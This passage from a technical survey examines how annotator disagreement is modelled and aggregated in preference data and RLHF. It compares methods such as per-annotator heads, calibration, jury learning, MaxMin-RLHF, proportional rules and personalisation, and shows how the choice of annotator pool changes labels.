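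With these labels, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 73% to between 78% and 82% for models trained on MultiPref. But the labels came from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges, and the extra information from those models could explain the whole gain. The labels also aren't evidence of how people differ, because each response received only one verdict.

Zhang and colleagues instead used the strengths and ties that annotators had reported. In their model, a difference in reward of less than 0.5 means a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 means a slight preference, and anything larger means a significant preference. These cutoffs also set the scale of the rewards. In the table below, A's average lead is 0.5 in both columns, and only the standard deviation of the difference changes.

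| Judgement | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 2% | 31% |
| A slightly better | 48% | 19% |
| Tie | 48% | 19% |
| B slightly better | 2% | 15% |
| B significantly better | 0% | 16% |

This model picked the preferred response as often as an ordinary reward model did, about 66% of the time on MultiPref and 68% on HelpSteer2. It was better at detecting strong disagreement. Zhang and colleagues measured this by AUROC, the chance that a random contested pair gets a higher disagreement score than a random agreed pair, which is 0.5 for random guessing. The new model scored 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, while ordinary Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. The new model would still rank a contested pair below an agreed one about four times in ten.

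A mean and a variance can't show that annotators split into two opposed camps. If half the annotators rate a response 1 out of 5 and the other half rate it 5, the fitted normal curve peaks at 3, a score nobody gave. A model that predicts a separate probability for each score can show both peaks, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) claims this advantage for its own design. Zhang and colleagues trained a model of this type on HelpSteer2's individual ratings. It had their best AUROC, 0.648, although it picked the preferred response slightly less often.

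The spread affects the language model only if the developer uses it in training. One option is to replace the average score with a low percentile of the predicted distribution, which penalises responses that some people would strongly dislike. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the merged data preferred the harmful answer for 25% of the prompts. This fell to 13% with a model that predicted a probability for each score, when they scored each answer by the first percentile of its distribution.

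But caution can also hurt a minority. In the earlier Pell Grant example, showing the information raises average well-being by 1.2 units with a standard deviation of 4.4, so the tenth percentile of a fitted normal curve is −4.4. The large benefit to the minority makes the spread so wide that a cautious developer would leave the information out.

### One output per annotator

In 2022 Aida Mostafazadeh Davani, Mark Díaz and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran proposed predicting each annotator's labels separately in tasks such as detecting hate speech. A shared network processes the text, and each annotator has a small output layer, called a head, that learns only from that person's labels.

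Each head needs enough examples from its own annotator to learn from. That rules out HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify its annotators, and probably HelpSteer3-Preference, which has few judgements per person. MultiPref is more promising, with an average of about 176 judgements per annotator.

Developers who need a single answer can average the heads, but this can give the same label as a majority vote. Suppose three heads put the chance that a post is hateful at 90%, 80% and 10%. The average is 60%, so the post gets the label "hateful", as it would after a 2–1 vote. The final label doesn't reflect the third annotator's view, even though the model learned it.

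Muhumuza and colleagues used this kind of averaging on HateXplain, where three annotators labelled each post. They trained one BERT model on majority labels, one on soft labels and a third with a head for each of the 106 annotators who had labelled at least 50 training posts.

| Result on test posts | Majority labels | Soft labels | Per-annotator heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when annotators agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
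| Accuracy when they disagreed | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Drop in accuracy, in points | 22.2 | 22.5 | 28.1 |
| Accuracy on contested posts with an "offensive" majority | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Confidence in wrong answers on hateful-or-offensive splits | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

The per-annotator model was the least accurate on contested posts but also the least overconfident. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changes to training can't solve the problem. They recommend changing the annotation instead, for example by using a graded scale of harm and recruiting annotators from the communities the posts target.

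The test doesn't support such a broad conclusion, because it counts the majority label as the right answer even on contested posts. A model that predicted the dissenter's label would be marked wrong. Some drop in accuracy is also unavoidable. Suppose 60% of a large pool would call a post hateful and 40% offensive, and a model correctly predicts that "hateful" is the more common view. With random panels of three, the model matches the majority label 77% of the time when the panel agrees and 60% of the time when it splits 2–1, a 17-point drop even though the model is always right about the pool.

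The per-annotator model was also at a disadvantage because it averaged the predicted votes of 106 people, while the reference label came from three. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that averaging can hide minority predictions. They suggest choosing whose predicted votes count, but HateXplain lacks the demographic information needed to choose by group.

Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, tested per-annotator heads under better conditions. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect labelled every comment in it as sexist or not. Each head could learn from at least about 1,500 comments, and the researchers combined only the heads of the three people who had judged the comment. The annotators were careful, labelling at least 95% of clear test items correctly and repeating their own earlier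 label 93% of the time, yet they disagreed on 34% of comments.

Here the per-annotator models did no worse than the others. Average macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives both categories equal weight, was between 0.751 and 0.755 for majority labels, soft labels and per-annotator heads. The extra drop on HateXplain may therefore come from sparse data and from averaging 106 heads, though the two studies also differ in language and task.

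### Comparing predictions with the votes

Accuracy against majority labels ignores how confident a prediction is. If annotators vote 3–2 for A, a model that gives A a 51% chance and one that gives it 99% both count as correct. The Brier score separates them by adding up the squared differences between the predicted and actual shares. The first model scores 0.09² + 0.09² = 0.016 and the second scores 0.39² + 0.39² = 0.304, where lower is better. The Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences instead, giving 0.18 and 0.78.

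Bazaid and Zubiaga found an average Manhattan distance of 0.508 with majority labels, 0.486 with soft labels and 0.470 with per-annotator heads. The improvement was often too small to distinguish from chance. Soft labels brought predictions closer to the votes on contested comments in seven of eight comparisons, but moved them further away on unanimous comments in six. Both results would follow if soft labels mostly made the model less certain about everything.

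Models with similar scores can also make opposite errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra had a macro-F1 of 0.799 on the combined Arabic test, against 0.771 for the better of the two small models trained on majority labels. But between 71% and 86% of its errors were false alarms, compared with 42% to 58% for the small models. It often labelled religious advice about women's dress as sexist when none of the three annotators had, while the small models tended to miss implicit sexism.

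In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the benefit of soft labels requires training on them. Five annotators rated each comment in a set of Instagram threads. The study used 9,553 comments that at least three annotators considered cyberbullying and that had a single most common severity level (mild, moderate or severe). All five chose the same level for only 4.1% of these comments.

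The five strongest models, including one trained on vote shares, were about equally accurate, with macro-F1 scores between 0.68 and 0.70. They differed much more in how well they fit the votes. Bisharat and colleagues started with a model trained on majority labels and improved its probabilities step by step.

| Step | Brier score | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels, no adjustment | 0.294 | 0% |
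| Temperature scaling | 0.182 | 50% |
| A more flexible adjustment, fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| A 12-parameter adjustment, fitted to vote shares | 0.144 | 67% |
| Training on vote shares, plus that adjustment | 0.137 | 70% |
| Estimated best possible score | 0.069 | 100% |

Temperature scaling divides all of a model's raw scores by one number. If a two-way classifier's raw scores are 3 points apart, it is 95% confident, and dividing them by 2 reduces this to 82% without changing which label it favours. The best possible score is above zero because five votes are only a sample of what people think.

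So about 95% of the total improvement came without retraining. The 12-parameter adjustment worked equally well when the researchers fitted it to one vote per comment instead of five, so a developer who has only one could use it too. The pattern partly held on two other datasets. Temperature scaling achieved 63% of the possible improvement in detecting irony and 27% in grading abuse, while training on vote shares raised these figures to 67% and 32%.

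The irony dataset also records annotators' gender. Men and women reached different majority labels on 26% of items, and a single shared prediction can't match both groups where they disagree. Training on vote shares slightly improved the fit to both groups compared with an adjusted majority-label model, but predictions still fitted women's votes less well than men's, by the same margin.

### Predicting which items divide people

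A model can score better on these measures without learning which items are contested. Suppose annotators agree on two thirds of pairs and split 2–1 on the rest. One model gives the majority's choice a 100% chance on every pair and another gives it 90%. Neither distinguishes contested pairs from agreed ones, but the second has a lower, and therefore better, average Brier score (0.050 against 0.074).

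Similarly, the cyberbullying models fitted 3–2 votes well, with Brier scores of 0.06 to 0.07, but did worse on unanimous comments, with scores of 0.32 to 0.34, because their predictions were rarely confident enough. When Bisharat and colleagues used a model's uncertainty to detect contested comments, the AUROC was 0.54, barely better than chance, and adjusting the probabilities didn't help. In the Arabic study, the small models had AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.67, while a simple word-frequency model had about 0.59.

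Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked language models directly what share of annotators would choose a label. The tasks covered hate speech, emotions and the preference judgements in HelpSteer2. They compared ordinary chat models with DeepSeek-R1 and related models, which were built on the same base models but had learned to reason at length on problems with checkable answers.

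On items where annotators were closely divided, the reasoning models' predictions were closer to the votes in only 18% of 50 comparisons. Asking the chat models to reason step by step before answering helped in 70% of comparisons. Ni and colleagues suggest that training on problems with one right answer makes a model worse at predicting several defensible ones. In a small sample, the reasoning models mostly predicted as if everyone would apply the guidelines the same way, while the chat models took annotators' different backgrounds into account.

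But the test on divided items favours models that predict near-even splits. The minority's share was always between a third and a half, so answering "50%" every time would be wrong by at most 17 percentage points. Both kinds of model had larger average errors than that on every task. On randomly chosen items, the reasoning models' predictions were closer to the vote shares in 62% of comparisons. Ni and colleagues also measured whether predicted disagreement rose and fell with actual disagreement. The reasoning models did better on this measure in 40% of comparisons, but the difference was not significant. The models date from early 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones.

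Language models that grade other models also fail to reflect disagreement between annotators. Zhang and colleagues found that one such judge named a winner in 74% of MultiPref pairs where annotators disagreed and 73% of those where they agreed. They used their model of individual ratings to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark graded by a language model. In 21 of these, the likely dispute was about whether to comply or refuse, and the judge always chose the response that complied. A model would therefore lose points on WildBench if its developer had deliberately designed it to avoid divisive answers or to refuse whenever some users would want a refusal.

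### From single texts to pairs of responses

Disagreement seems harder to predict for preference judgements than for labels on single texts. Ni and colleagues trained two small models on annotators' vote shares. On hate speech, the correlations between predicted and actual disagreement were 0.43 and 0.55. On HelpSteer2, a preference dataset, they were 0.00 and 0.02, and the best large language model, prompted to reason step by step, reached 0.23. Preference disagreement may be harder to predict because a single text can contain an obvious source of dispute, such as an insult that could be a joke, whereas disagreement about a pair depends on how the two responses differ and which differences each annotator cares about.

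Adjusting a finished model, though easy, is also less useful in RLHF. A content moderator can read the adjusted probabilities directly, but a language model trains against the reward scores. Dividing every score by 2 has the same effect as doubling the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which developers can already do. It weakens the push towards the majority's choice as much on pairs where everyone agrees as on contested pairs.

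## Rules that give minority groups a guaranteed weight

A developer who predicts each annotator's vote must still choose how to combine votes that conflict. If the developer takes the majority of the predicted votes, the same people are outvoted as before. Several rules instead give each group a guarantee, such as seats on a panel, a minimum level of satisfaction or a share of the responses.

### One prompt under four rules

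Suppose users ask a chatbot how mortgages work. Response A is brief and technical, B adds definitions of the main terms, and C explains everything in plain language. Of these users, 70% know some finance and 30% don't. The table shows how much each group values each response, on a common scale from 0 to 10.

| Response | Value to the 70% | Value to the 30% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 7.0 |
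| B | 9 | 3 | 7.2 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |

Four rules give four different results:

| Rule | What the model writes | Value to the 70% | Value to the 30% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A | 10 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Highest average | B | 9 | 3 | 7.2 |
| Best for the worst-off group | C | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Proportional sampling | A 70% of the time, C 30% | 8.8 | 1.8 | 6.7 |

Proportional sampling gives each group its favourite response as often as the group's size warrants. But both groups would be better off if the model always wrote B, so dividing the responses fairly doesn't ensure that each group gets a fair share of the benefit. A developer who has only votes can't detect this, because the votes would be the same if the groups valued B at 6.1 and 0.1, and then both would do better under sampling than with B alone.

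### Choosing the panel

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the designer of a system decide who sits on a simulated panel. They built it to detect toxic comments, using a dataset of 107,620 comments that 17,280 people had rated from 0 to 4. It works in four steps:

1. A model learns to predict how each annotator would rate any comment.
2. The designer fills the seats on a jury, usually twelve, by characteristics such as gender, race or politics.
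3. The system draws annotators who fit the description, predicts their ratings and averages them.
4. It repeats the draw 100 times and uses the median jury's result.

Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to design juries, and could analyse designs from 16 of them. On average, these juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White people in the original dataset and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. Using these juries instead of a standard classifier trained on combined ratings changed 13.6% of decisions. The comments whose labels changed were more divisive, with two annotators disagreeing about them 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the rest.

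The 13.6% probably overstates the effect of the juries' make-up, because the comparison also replaced the standard classifier with a more accurate one. Running the new model with a jury that matched the original dataset would have separated the two effects.

Seats don't guarantee influence, either. If the 30% in the mortgage example get four of the twelve seats, they still lose a majority vote by 8 to 4. If the jury averages its ratings instead, B beats A by 7.0 to 6.7. If the minority gets seven seats, C wins. The designer therefore decides the outcome by allocating the seats, and Gordon and colleagues accept that someone who picks racist jurors will get a racist model. They reply that ordinary training also favours some people's views, but without making the choice visible. They recommend publishing the jury's make-up and letting outsiders try other juries. Their software can also find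 the smallest change to a jury that would reverse a decision.

### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed training the language model for whichever group it currently serves worst. The objective is

max over π, min over groups u, of (average score of π under group u's reward model) − c × KL

where π is the language model and c × KL is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The method doesn't need demographic labels, but it does need to know which judgements came from the same person. It finds the groups by expectation-maximisation, the kind of repeated estimation that Dawid and Skene used:

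1. Start with a fixed number of reward models.
2. Assign each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices.
3. Retrain each reward model on its own annotators, and repeat from step 2 until the groups settle.

The language model then trains in rounds. Each round moves the model towards the preferences of the group whose average score is currently lowest.

To test this, Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 imitate annotators from two groups with different preferences. A single reward model trained on equal numbers from each group predicted their choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. When the first group had ten times as many annotators, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

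They then compared trained language models with the starting model, Tulu2-7B, on three pairs of groups. The MaxMin models won between 54.5% and 60% of comparisons for every group. Models trained with a single reward model on the ten-to-one mix won 54–56% for the majority but only 45–46% for the minority. However, the MaxMin reward models seem to have learned from equal numbers of annotators from each group. The MaxMin advantage over a single reward model that also had an equal mix was between one and eight percentage points, on 50 prompts with GPT-4 as the judge. This is weak evidence from models much less capable than current ones.

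The rule also ignores how large each group is. *MPO* (2025), which proposes another way to combine preferences, relates the rule's objective to a weighted average of the groups' scores, using the least favourable weights possible. In the mortgage example, the rule would choose C even if only 1% of users were beginners, and the other 99% would get a value of 6 instead of 10. Defenders can reply that the rule is meant to protect small groups. A developer could set a minimum group size or mix the lowest score with the average, but would then have to justify the cutoff or the mix.

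A guaranteed weight is harder to justify for careless annotators. Suppose some people click at random, and the method puts them in their own group, with fitted scores of 1 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. The lowest score in any group is now 0 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, so the rule switches from C to B because of a meaningless one-point difference in the random clickers' scores.

Preference judgements also don't determine which group is worst off. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 points to every score in the beginners' reward model leaves its predictions unchanged. But the beginners' scores would then be 10 for A, 13 for B and 16 for C, and the rule would choose A instead of C. "Worst off" has a meaning only after someone sets a zero point for each group, perhaps at the starting model's score.

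### A proportional share of the responses

The simplest proportional rule, which voting theorists call random dictatorship, is to draw one person at random and use their favourite response. A group that makes up 30% of the people then has a 30% chance of choosing each response, and nobody can gain by lying about their favourite. But the rule requires knowing people's favourites, and preference datasets usually contain only comparisons of two responses.

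Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, developed an approximation that uses only the vote on each pair. For each response a, let u(a) be the smallest share of the vote that it receives against any other response. Everyone whose favourite is a votes for it every time, so no more than u(a) of the population can rank it first. The model then writes each response with probability

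π(a) = u(a) / (sum of u over all responses)

In the mortgage example, A gets 70% against both alternatives, so u(A) is 0.7. B gets 30% against A, and C gets 30% against both alternatives, so u(B) and u(C) are both 0.3. The probabilities are 54% for A, 23% for B and 23% for C.

B gets 23% even though it is nobody's favourite, because the same pairwise votes could come from a population in which some people do prefer B. If 40% of people ranked the responses A, B, C, another 30% ranked them A, C, B, and the last 30% ranked them B, C, A, every pairwise vote would be the same as before, but the minority's favourite would be B. The formula therefore gives weight to both B and C. As a result, each group's favourite appears only 77% as often as exact proportionality would require.

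Kim and colleagues prove that, with M responses, no method that uses only pairwise votes can always guarantee every group more than 2/M of its proportional share. With 20 responses, the limit is a tenth of that share. A method also can't both guarantee minorities a share and always choose the Condorcet winner, because always choosing that winner leaves no share for other responses.

They do limit what a group can gain by lying. If the beginners claimed to prefer A to B, they could raise C's chance from 23% to 30%, but no lie could raise it further. With the values above, that lie would leave them slightly worse off, because they would lose the 23% chance of getting B.

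In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the proportional rule's choices beat a randomly chosen film in 60% of votes, compared with 78% for standard RLHF. But every film received at least 49% of its proportional share on average, whereas RLHF gave some films nothing. Results for language models were less clear. When GPT-4.1 judged responses by groups that differed in preferred style, the lowest share rose from 38% of the proportional level to 50%, with little loss in quality. For groups that differed in expertise, the lowest share rose only from 13% to 14%.

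Sampling also means that a user can ask the same question twice and get different kinds of answers. A beginner who asks about mortgages ten times would get the plain explanation about three times. This may be welcome in stories or images, where people often want variety, but not in advice. Sampling is worse still when the question has a right answer. If 30% of annotators overlooked a bug, a proportional rule would give users the broken program 30% of the time.

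### Several reward models instead of one

One answer to the problem of inconsistent responses is to keep the different views in separate models and decide later how to use them. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a small set of reward models, each with its own weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of reward models that prefer A equals the share of annotators who do. The error is

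average of (share of reward models preferring A − share of annotators preferring A)²

The mortgage example needs only two reward models. One ranks the responses A, B, C and has weight 0.7, while the other ranks them C, B, A and has weight 0.3. A developer could train a language model on each and then show users both answers, merge the two answers into one, let users choose a model, or pick a model at random for each request.

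The method needs several votes on each pair, but not the annotators' identities or groups. The first reward model learns the vote shares, and each new one learns the error that the existing models together still make. The method recalculates the weights after adding each model.

A small set of reward models can come close to matching the votes. If a developer could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen people, the expected error on a pair with vote share p would be p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 0.01 when k is 25. Halpern and colleagues trained eight reward models on each of four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Two to four models were enough to beat the lowest error possible for a single model that must back one response outright, which is 0.09 for a 70–30 vote.

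This is a lenient comparison, because an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict a 70% vote exactly. Separate models have the advantage that each can rank a different response highest. Halpern and colleagues checked this by having the reward models rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts, as a stand-in for training separate language models. The rankings differed.

A set of reward models can match the votes without containing people's actual views. Three reward models with the 40–30–30 rankings described above would also be perfectly calibrated, but none of them would put C first. The beginners would never get their favourite response, even though the set reproduces their share of every vote.

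Halpern and colleagues also prove that developers can remove outlying reward models with a limited loss of calibration. They call a reward model an outlier if its rate of disagreement with a randomly chosen annotator exceeds a chosen multiple (at least 2) of the lowest possible rate, plus a margin. In the mortgage example, the majority's reward model disagrees with annotators 30% of the time and the minority's disagrees 70% of the time. If the set of models is perfectly calibrated, the margin is zero and the cutoff can be as low as 60%, which makes the minority's model an outlier. With a calibration error of 0.01, the cutoff rises to at least 90% and the minority's model stays. Better calibration can therefore make it easier to remove a minority's model, so developers who remove outliers should check whose views those models represent.

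### Compressing many rankings into a few

When annotators have ranked all the responses, a developer can look for a small panel of rankings that represents everyone. Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, ask what such a panel can guarantee. With n annotators and k rankings on the panel, each place stands for n/k annotators. They consider three requirements, which apply to any group large enough to fill t places:

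- Positional: if the group puts a response in its top three, for example, at least t rankings on the panel must do so too.
- Solid coalitions: if the group agrees on which responses belong at the top, in any order, at least t rankings on the panel must have the same responses at the top.
- Pairwise: if the group prefers A to B, at least t rankings on the panel must put A above B.

Suppose seven of ten annotators rank the mortgage responses A, B, C and three rank them C, B, A. On a panel of four, each place represents 2.5 annotators, so the three are entitled to one place. On a panel of three, each place represents 3.33 annotators, so they are entitled to none. Whether a 30% group is guaranteed a place therefore depends on how many models the developer can put on the panel.

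One efficient procedure can always satisfy the positional requirement, and another can always satisfy the requirement for solid coalitions. The pairwise requirement is sometimes impossible to meet. Suppose a panel of two rankings must represent the rankings of four annotators. If all four annotators prefer A to B, both rankings on the panel must place A above B, and if only two or three do, at least one must. Halpern and colleagues construct four rankings of 24 responses for which these requirements form cycles that no two rankings can satisfy. They prove that such cases exist for every panel of two or more rankings, as long as there are at least two more annotators than places on the panel.

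The impossibility may seldom matter in practice. A computer search with four annotators, two places and up to seven responses found no case where the three requirements conflict. All three can also hold at once when preferences are single-peaked, as in the mortgage example. This means that the responses can be arranged on a line, such as from technical to plain, and that on each side of their own ideal, everyone prefers the responses closer to it. The result doesn't contradict the one on pairwise calibration, which allows small errors on average instead of requiring a minimum on every pair. A bigger practical obstacle is that the method needs complete rankings, which most annotators never give.

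### A guarantee for every named group

So far, everyone has received responses from the same model or the same mixture. No such mixture can fully satisfy both groups in the mortgage example. The 70% group's best response is worth 10 to it, and the 30% group's best is worth 6 to it. To give each group as large a fraction of its best as possible, the model should write B half of the time and C the other half. The groups then get 7.5 and 4.5, so each gets 75% of its best.

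A model that knows something about its users can do better. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) let the probability of each response depend on which groups the user belongs to. The developer names the groups in advance, and they can overlap. Overlap creates a difficulty because a coffee expert over 60 belongs to two groups but can receive only one response. Learning separately for every combination of groups would solve this, but ten groups can produce 1,024 combinations, most with very little data.

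The method instead keeps one set of response probabilities and one weight for each group. It draws each user's response from a weighted mix of the probabilities for that user's groups. When the user compares two responses, the method adjusts the probabilities for all those groups and gives more weight to any group whose probabilities did better than the mix. The final model averages the mixes from every round.

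The measure of success is each group's distortion, where 1 is perfect. With enough comparisons, the best possible limit for a whole population (2.53 under the assumptions of the earlier example) also holds for each named group. If the members of a group share a favourite response that the model can choose, the group's distortion approaches 1. Adding groups requires little extra data, but smaller groups require more comparisons in total. A 3% group needs about ten times as many as a 30% group for the same accuracy.

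Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups. The method used one simulated comparison per person, derived from the ratings. The distortion of the worst-served group averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning, which serves everyone the same mixture. Choosing a coffee at random gave 1.12, so the worst-served group fared worse when everyone was served the population's overall preference than when preferences were ignored. In a second test, a language model rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" in the role of different people, and the distortion was 1.07 for the method and 1.36 for Nash learning. Both tests used a fixed list of options, so they don't show that the method works when a language model writes freely.

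### Who defines the groups

The groupwise guarantee protects only the groups that a developer names. Brodkey and colleagues chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at part of the data. A group that nobody thought of, such as people who dislike bitter drinks, gets no guarantee of its own.

Demographic groups are also a poor guide to individual preferences. Gordon and colleagues found that a standard classifier's predictions of an individual's toxicity rating were off by 0.90 points on average. Adding information about annotators' demographic groups reduced the error to 0.81, and adding information about the individual annotators reduced it to 0.61. Group membership alone therefore accounted for less than a third of the improvement, which is why their juries consist of individual annotators instead of one typical member per group.

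MaxMin-RLHF finds groups from people's votes, but the developer still has to choose how many to look for. With two groups, a 5% minority may be absorbed into a larger group, and with twenty, some groups may be mostly noise. Pairwise calibration needs no groups, but it can match the votes without recovering anyone's actual view, as the two sets of rankings for the mortgage example show.

### A separate model for each user

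In the limiting case, each user is a group of one and gets their own favourite response. In the mortgage example, this yields values of 10 and 6 and an average of 8.8, compared with 7.2 for the best shared response. Gârbacea (2026) argues for this approach in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*. On Gârbacea's account, a combined reward signal serves an "average user" who may not exist, and people with unusual preferences get worse service on every dimension where they differ. Personalisation would help them without making anyone else worse off.

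That last claim depends on how well the system recognises its users. If it identifies a user's group correctly with probability q and otherwise gives the other group's favourite, the 70% get 6 + 4q on average and the 30% get 6q. Compared with always writing B, this raises the overall average once q exceeds 65%, but the 70% benefit only once q exceeds 75%. Below 75%, personalisation helps beginners but leaves everyone else worse off.

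Learning what one person wants also takes data that most people never provide. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, address this by assuming that people care about the same underlying features in different proportions. All users' judgements determine the features, and each person's judgements determine only a short list of weights. When even the weights are too much to learn, they group similar people and train one reward model per group. Grouping reduces random error but brings back some of the averaging that personalisation was supposed to avoid.

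Gârbacea considers the computing demands manageable, because a system can store a small set of adjustments for each user instead of a whole model, and existing software can serve thousands of these sets on one graphics processor. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% from personalisation on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised writing and classification. These gains show that personalisation can improve performance on such tasks, but not that it resolves conflicts over values.

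Critics also worry that a model which knows a person's weaknesses could manipulate them, or tell them only what they already believe. Gârbacea takes this seriously, but replies that a shared model also pushes people, towards the majority's norms. The proposed safeguards include letting users inspect and delete what the system has learned about them, and exposing them to other viewpoints. Another objection is that nobody can hold a company to a common standard if every user has a different model. Gârbacea's answer is to limit what can vary:

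| Treatment | Examples |
|---|---|
| Free to vary | Tone, length, format, level of expertise |
| Varies only with safeguards | Political or moral topics, vulnerable users |
| The same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety information, harm to other people |

The division is sensible for the mortgage example, where giving one person a plain explanation doesn't harm anyone else. But people also disagree about what belongs in the last row. One annotator may see a blunt answer about drugs as useful safety information, while another sees it as harmful. A personalised system can't settle this separately for each of them, because the same rule has to apply to both. For the part of the model that everyone shares, the developer still has to choose between majority, average, worst-off and proportional rules to combine their judgements.

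## Whose values the combined label carries

A majority vote reflects the preferences of the annotators the developer hires, so hiring can change the label even when the aggregation rule and people's preferences stay the same. Suppose a company hires 100 annotators in one country, where 70% prefer response A, and 50 in another, where 80% prefer response B. A wins by 80 votes to 70. If the company instead hires 100 people in each country and the percentages hold, B wins by 110 to 90.

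### Experts and crowdworkers

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, measured how much the choice of pool matters in MultiPref. Two ordinary crowdworkers and two experts who passed a screening labelled each pair in that dataset. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs, which therefore have no expert majority without a tie-breaking rule. Jha's main analysis avoids such rules by using only the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The two pools gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs, counting ties, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%, or about 265 pairs. Similarly, when the MT-Bench benchmark's authors and recruited experts judged its responses, they chose opposite winners in 8.5% of the 246 cases where each group was unanimous.

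Some of these reversals would occur even if the pools had identical preferences. If two of four annotators prefer A and two prefer B, splitting them at random into two pairs puts the like-minded people together one time in three, which would look like a clash between pools even if all four came from the same one. The 9.2% is therefore better evidence of how easily a label changes when a developer hires different people than of how much experts' and crowdworkers' values differ.

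The tie-breaking rule makes an even bigger difference. Jha tried several on all 10,461 pairs.

| How two annotators who disagree become one label | Pools give different labels | Pools name opposite winners |
|---|---|---|
| A if either chose it, otherwise B | 44.9% | 29.8% |
| A if either chose it, otherwise a tie | 49.8% | 16.8% |
| B if either chose it, otherwise a tie | 36.6% | 9.4% |
| Always a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% |
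| No label (leaves 2,885 pairs) | 23.6% | 9.2% |

The last two rows describe the same 265 or so reversals. If every split counts as a tie, the pools can pick opposite winners only when both are unanimous, so the number of reversals stays the same while the total grows from 2,885 pairs to 10,461. The first row is so high because labelling splits as A creates conflicts. If one expert chooses A, the other chooses B, and both crowdworkers choose B, the experts' label becomes A and the pools seem to disagree, although three of the four people preferred B. Annotators in MultiPref also favoured the second response considerably more often than the first, so labelling a split as A often conflicts with the other pool's label.

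### Why the rankings matched

Despite these reversals, the experts' labels and the crowdworkers' labels ranked the six language models in MultiPref in the same order. A ranking depends on each model's average, and opposite changes cancel in an average. If switching pools in 1,000 comparisons between two models moves 46 wins from the first model to the second and 46 the other way, neither model's win rate changes. But 92 labels are reversed, and a reward model is trained on the individual labels.

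The effect on a reward model depends on which labels change. If the reversals have nothing to do with the text, they act as noise, and the reward model will average much of it out. If experts reject confident mistakes that crowdworkers accept, the two sets of labels will train reward models that favour different things. Jha trained no reward models and treats this part of the argument as a conjecture. But there is some sign of a systematic difference. Switching pools typically moved a model's win rate by 1.9 percentage points. Each model appears in about 3,500 comparisons, so by a rough calculation chance alone would move it by about one point.

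The matching rankings were also partly luck. Two of the six models were only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places. When Jha repeatedly resampled the pairs, at least one model changed position in 28% of the samples. For ten models spread over the same range, the estimated chance is 86%, and for twenty it is almost 100%. These estimates assume that the shifts are independent and follow a normal curve, and six models are too few to test this properly.

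Language models that act as judges lean towards the crowdworkers. Jha had three open-weight models judge a sample of 2,500 pairs with the responses in both orders. On pairs where the judge gave the same verdict both times, all three agreed with the crowdworkers' majority more often than with the experts', by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. One judge agreed with the crowdworkers on 53.8% of these pairs and with the experts on 46.9%, so a developer could report either figure as its agreement with humans. Jha suggests that the cause may be that the judges' own training data came from crowdworkers, but had no way to check. A larger flaw was that the judges reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of pairs when the order of the responses changed.

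### What a majority erases

In 2021 Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Aida Mostafazadeh Davani and Mark Díaz found that majority labels match some annotators and demographic groups more closely than others. They later proposed a separate output for each annotator. In *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), Eve Fleisig, Rediet Abebe and Dan Klein considered statements about a particular group, whose members may make up only a few of the raters.

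Suppose a statement insults a group that makes up 10% of the annotator pool, and 80% of that group find it offensive, compared with 20% of everyone else. By majority vote, a random panel of five would label the statement offensive 11% of the time, while a panel of five from the targeted group would do so 94% of the time.

To find out what a vote loses in practice, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, used DICES, a set of 350 conversations with chatbots. The same 123 people judged whether the chatbot's response in each conversation was safe. The method infers the rules behind the judgements:

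1. A language model marks which of a fixed list of features each conversation contains, such as a false factual claim by the user or a change of subject by the chatbot.
2. For each demographic group, a program looks for combinations of features that predict when most of its members call a response unsafe.
3. The researchers do the same for the majority of all annotators, and remove the rules that the group and the overall majority share.
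4. They count the conversations that the group called unsafe and the overall majority called safe, and check how many of these the group's remaining rules can explain.

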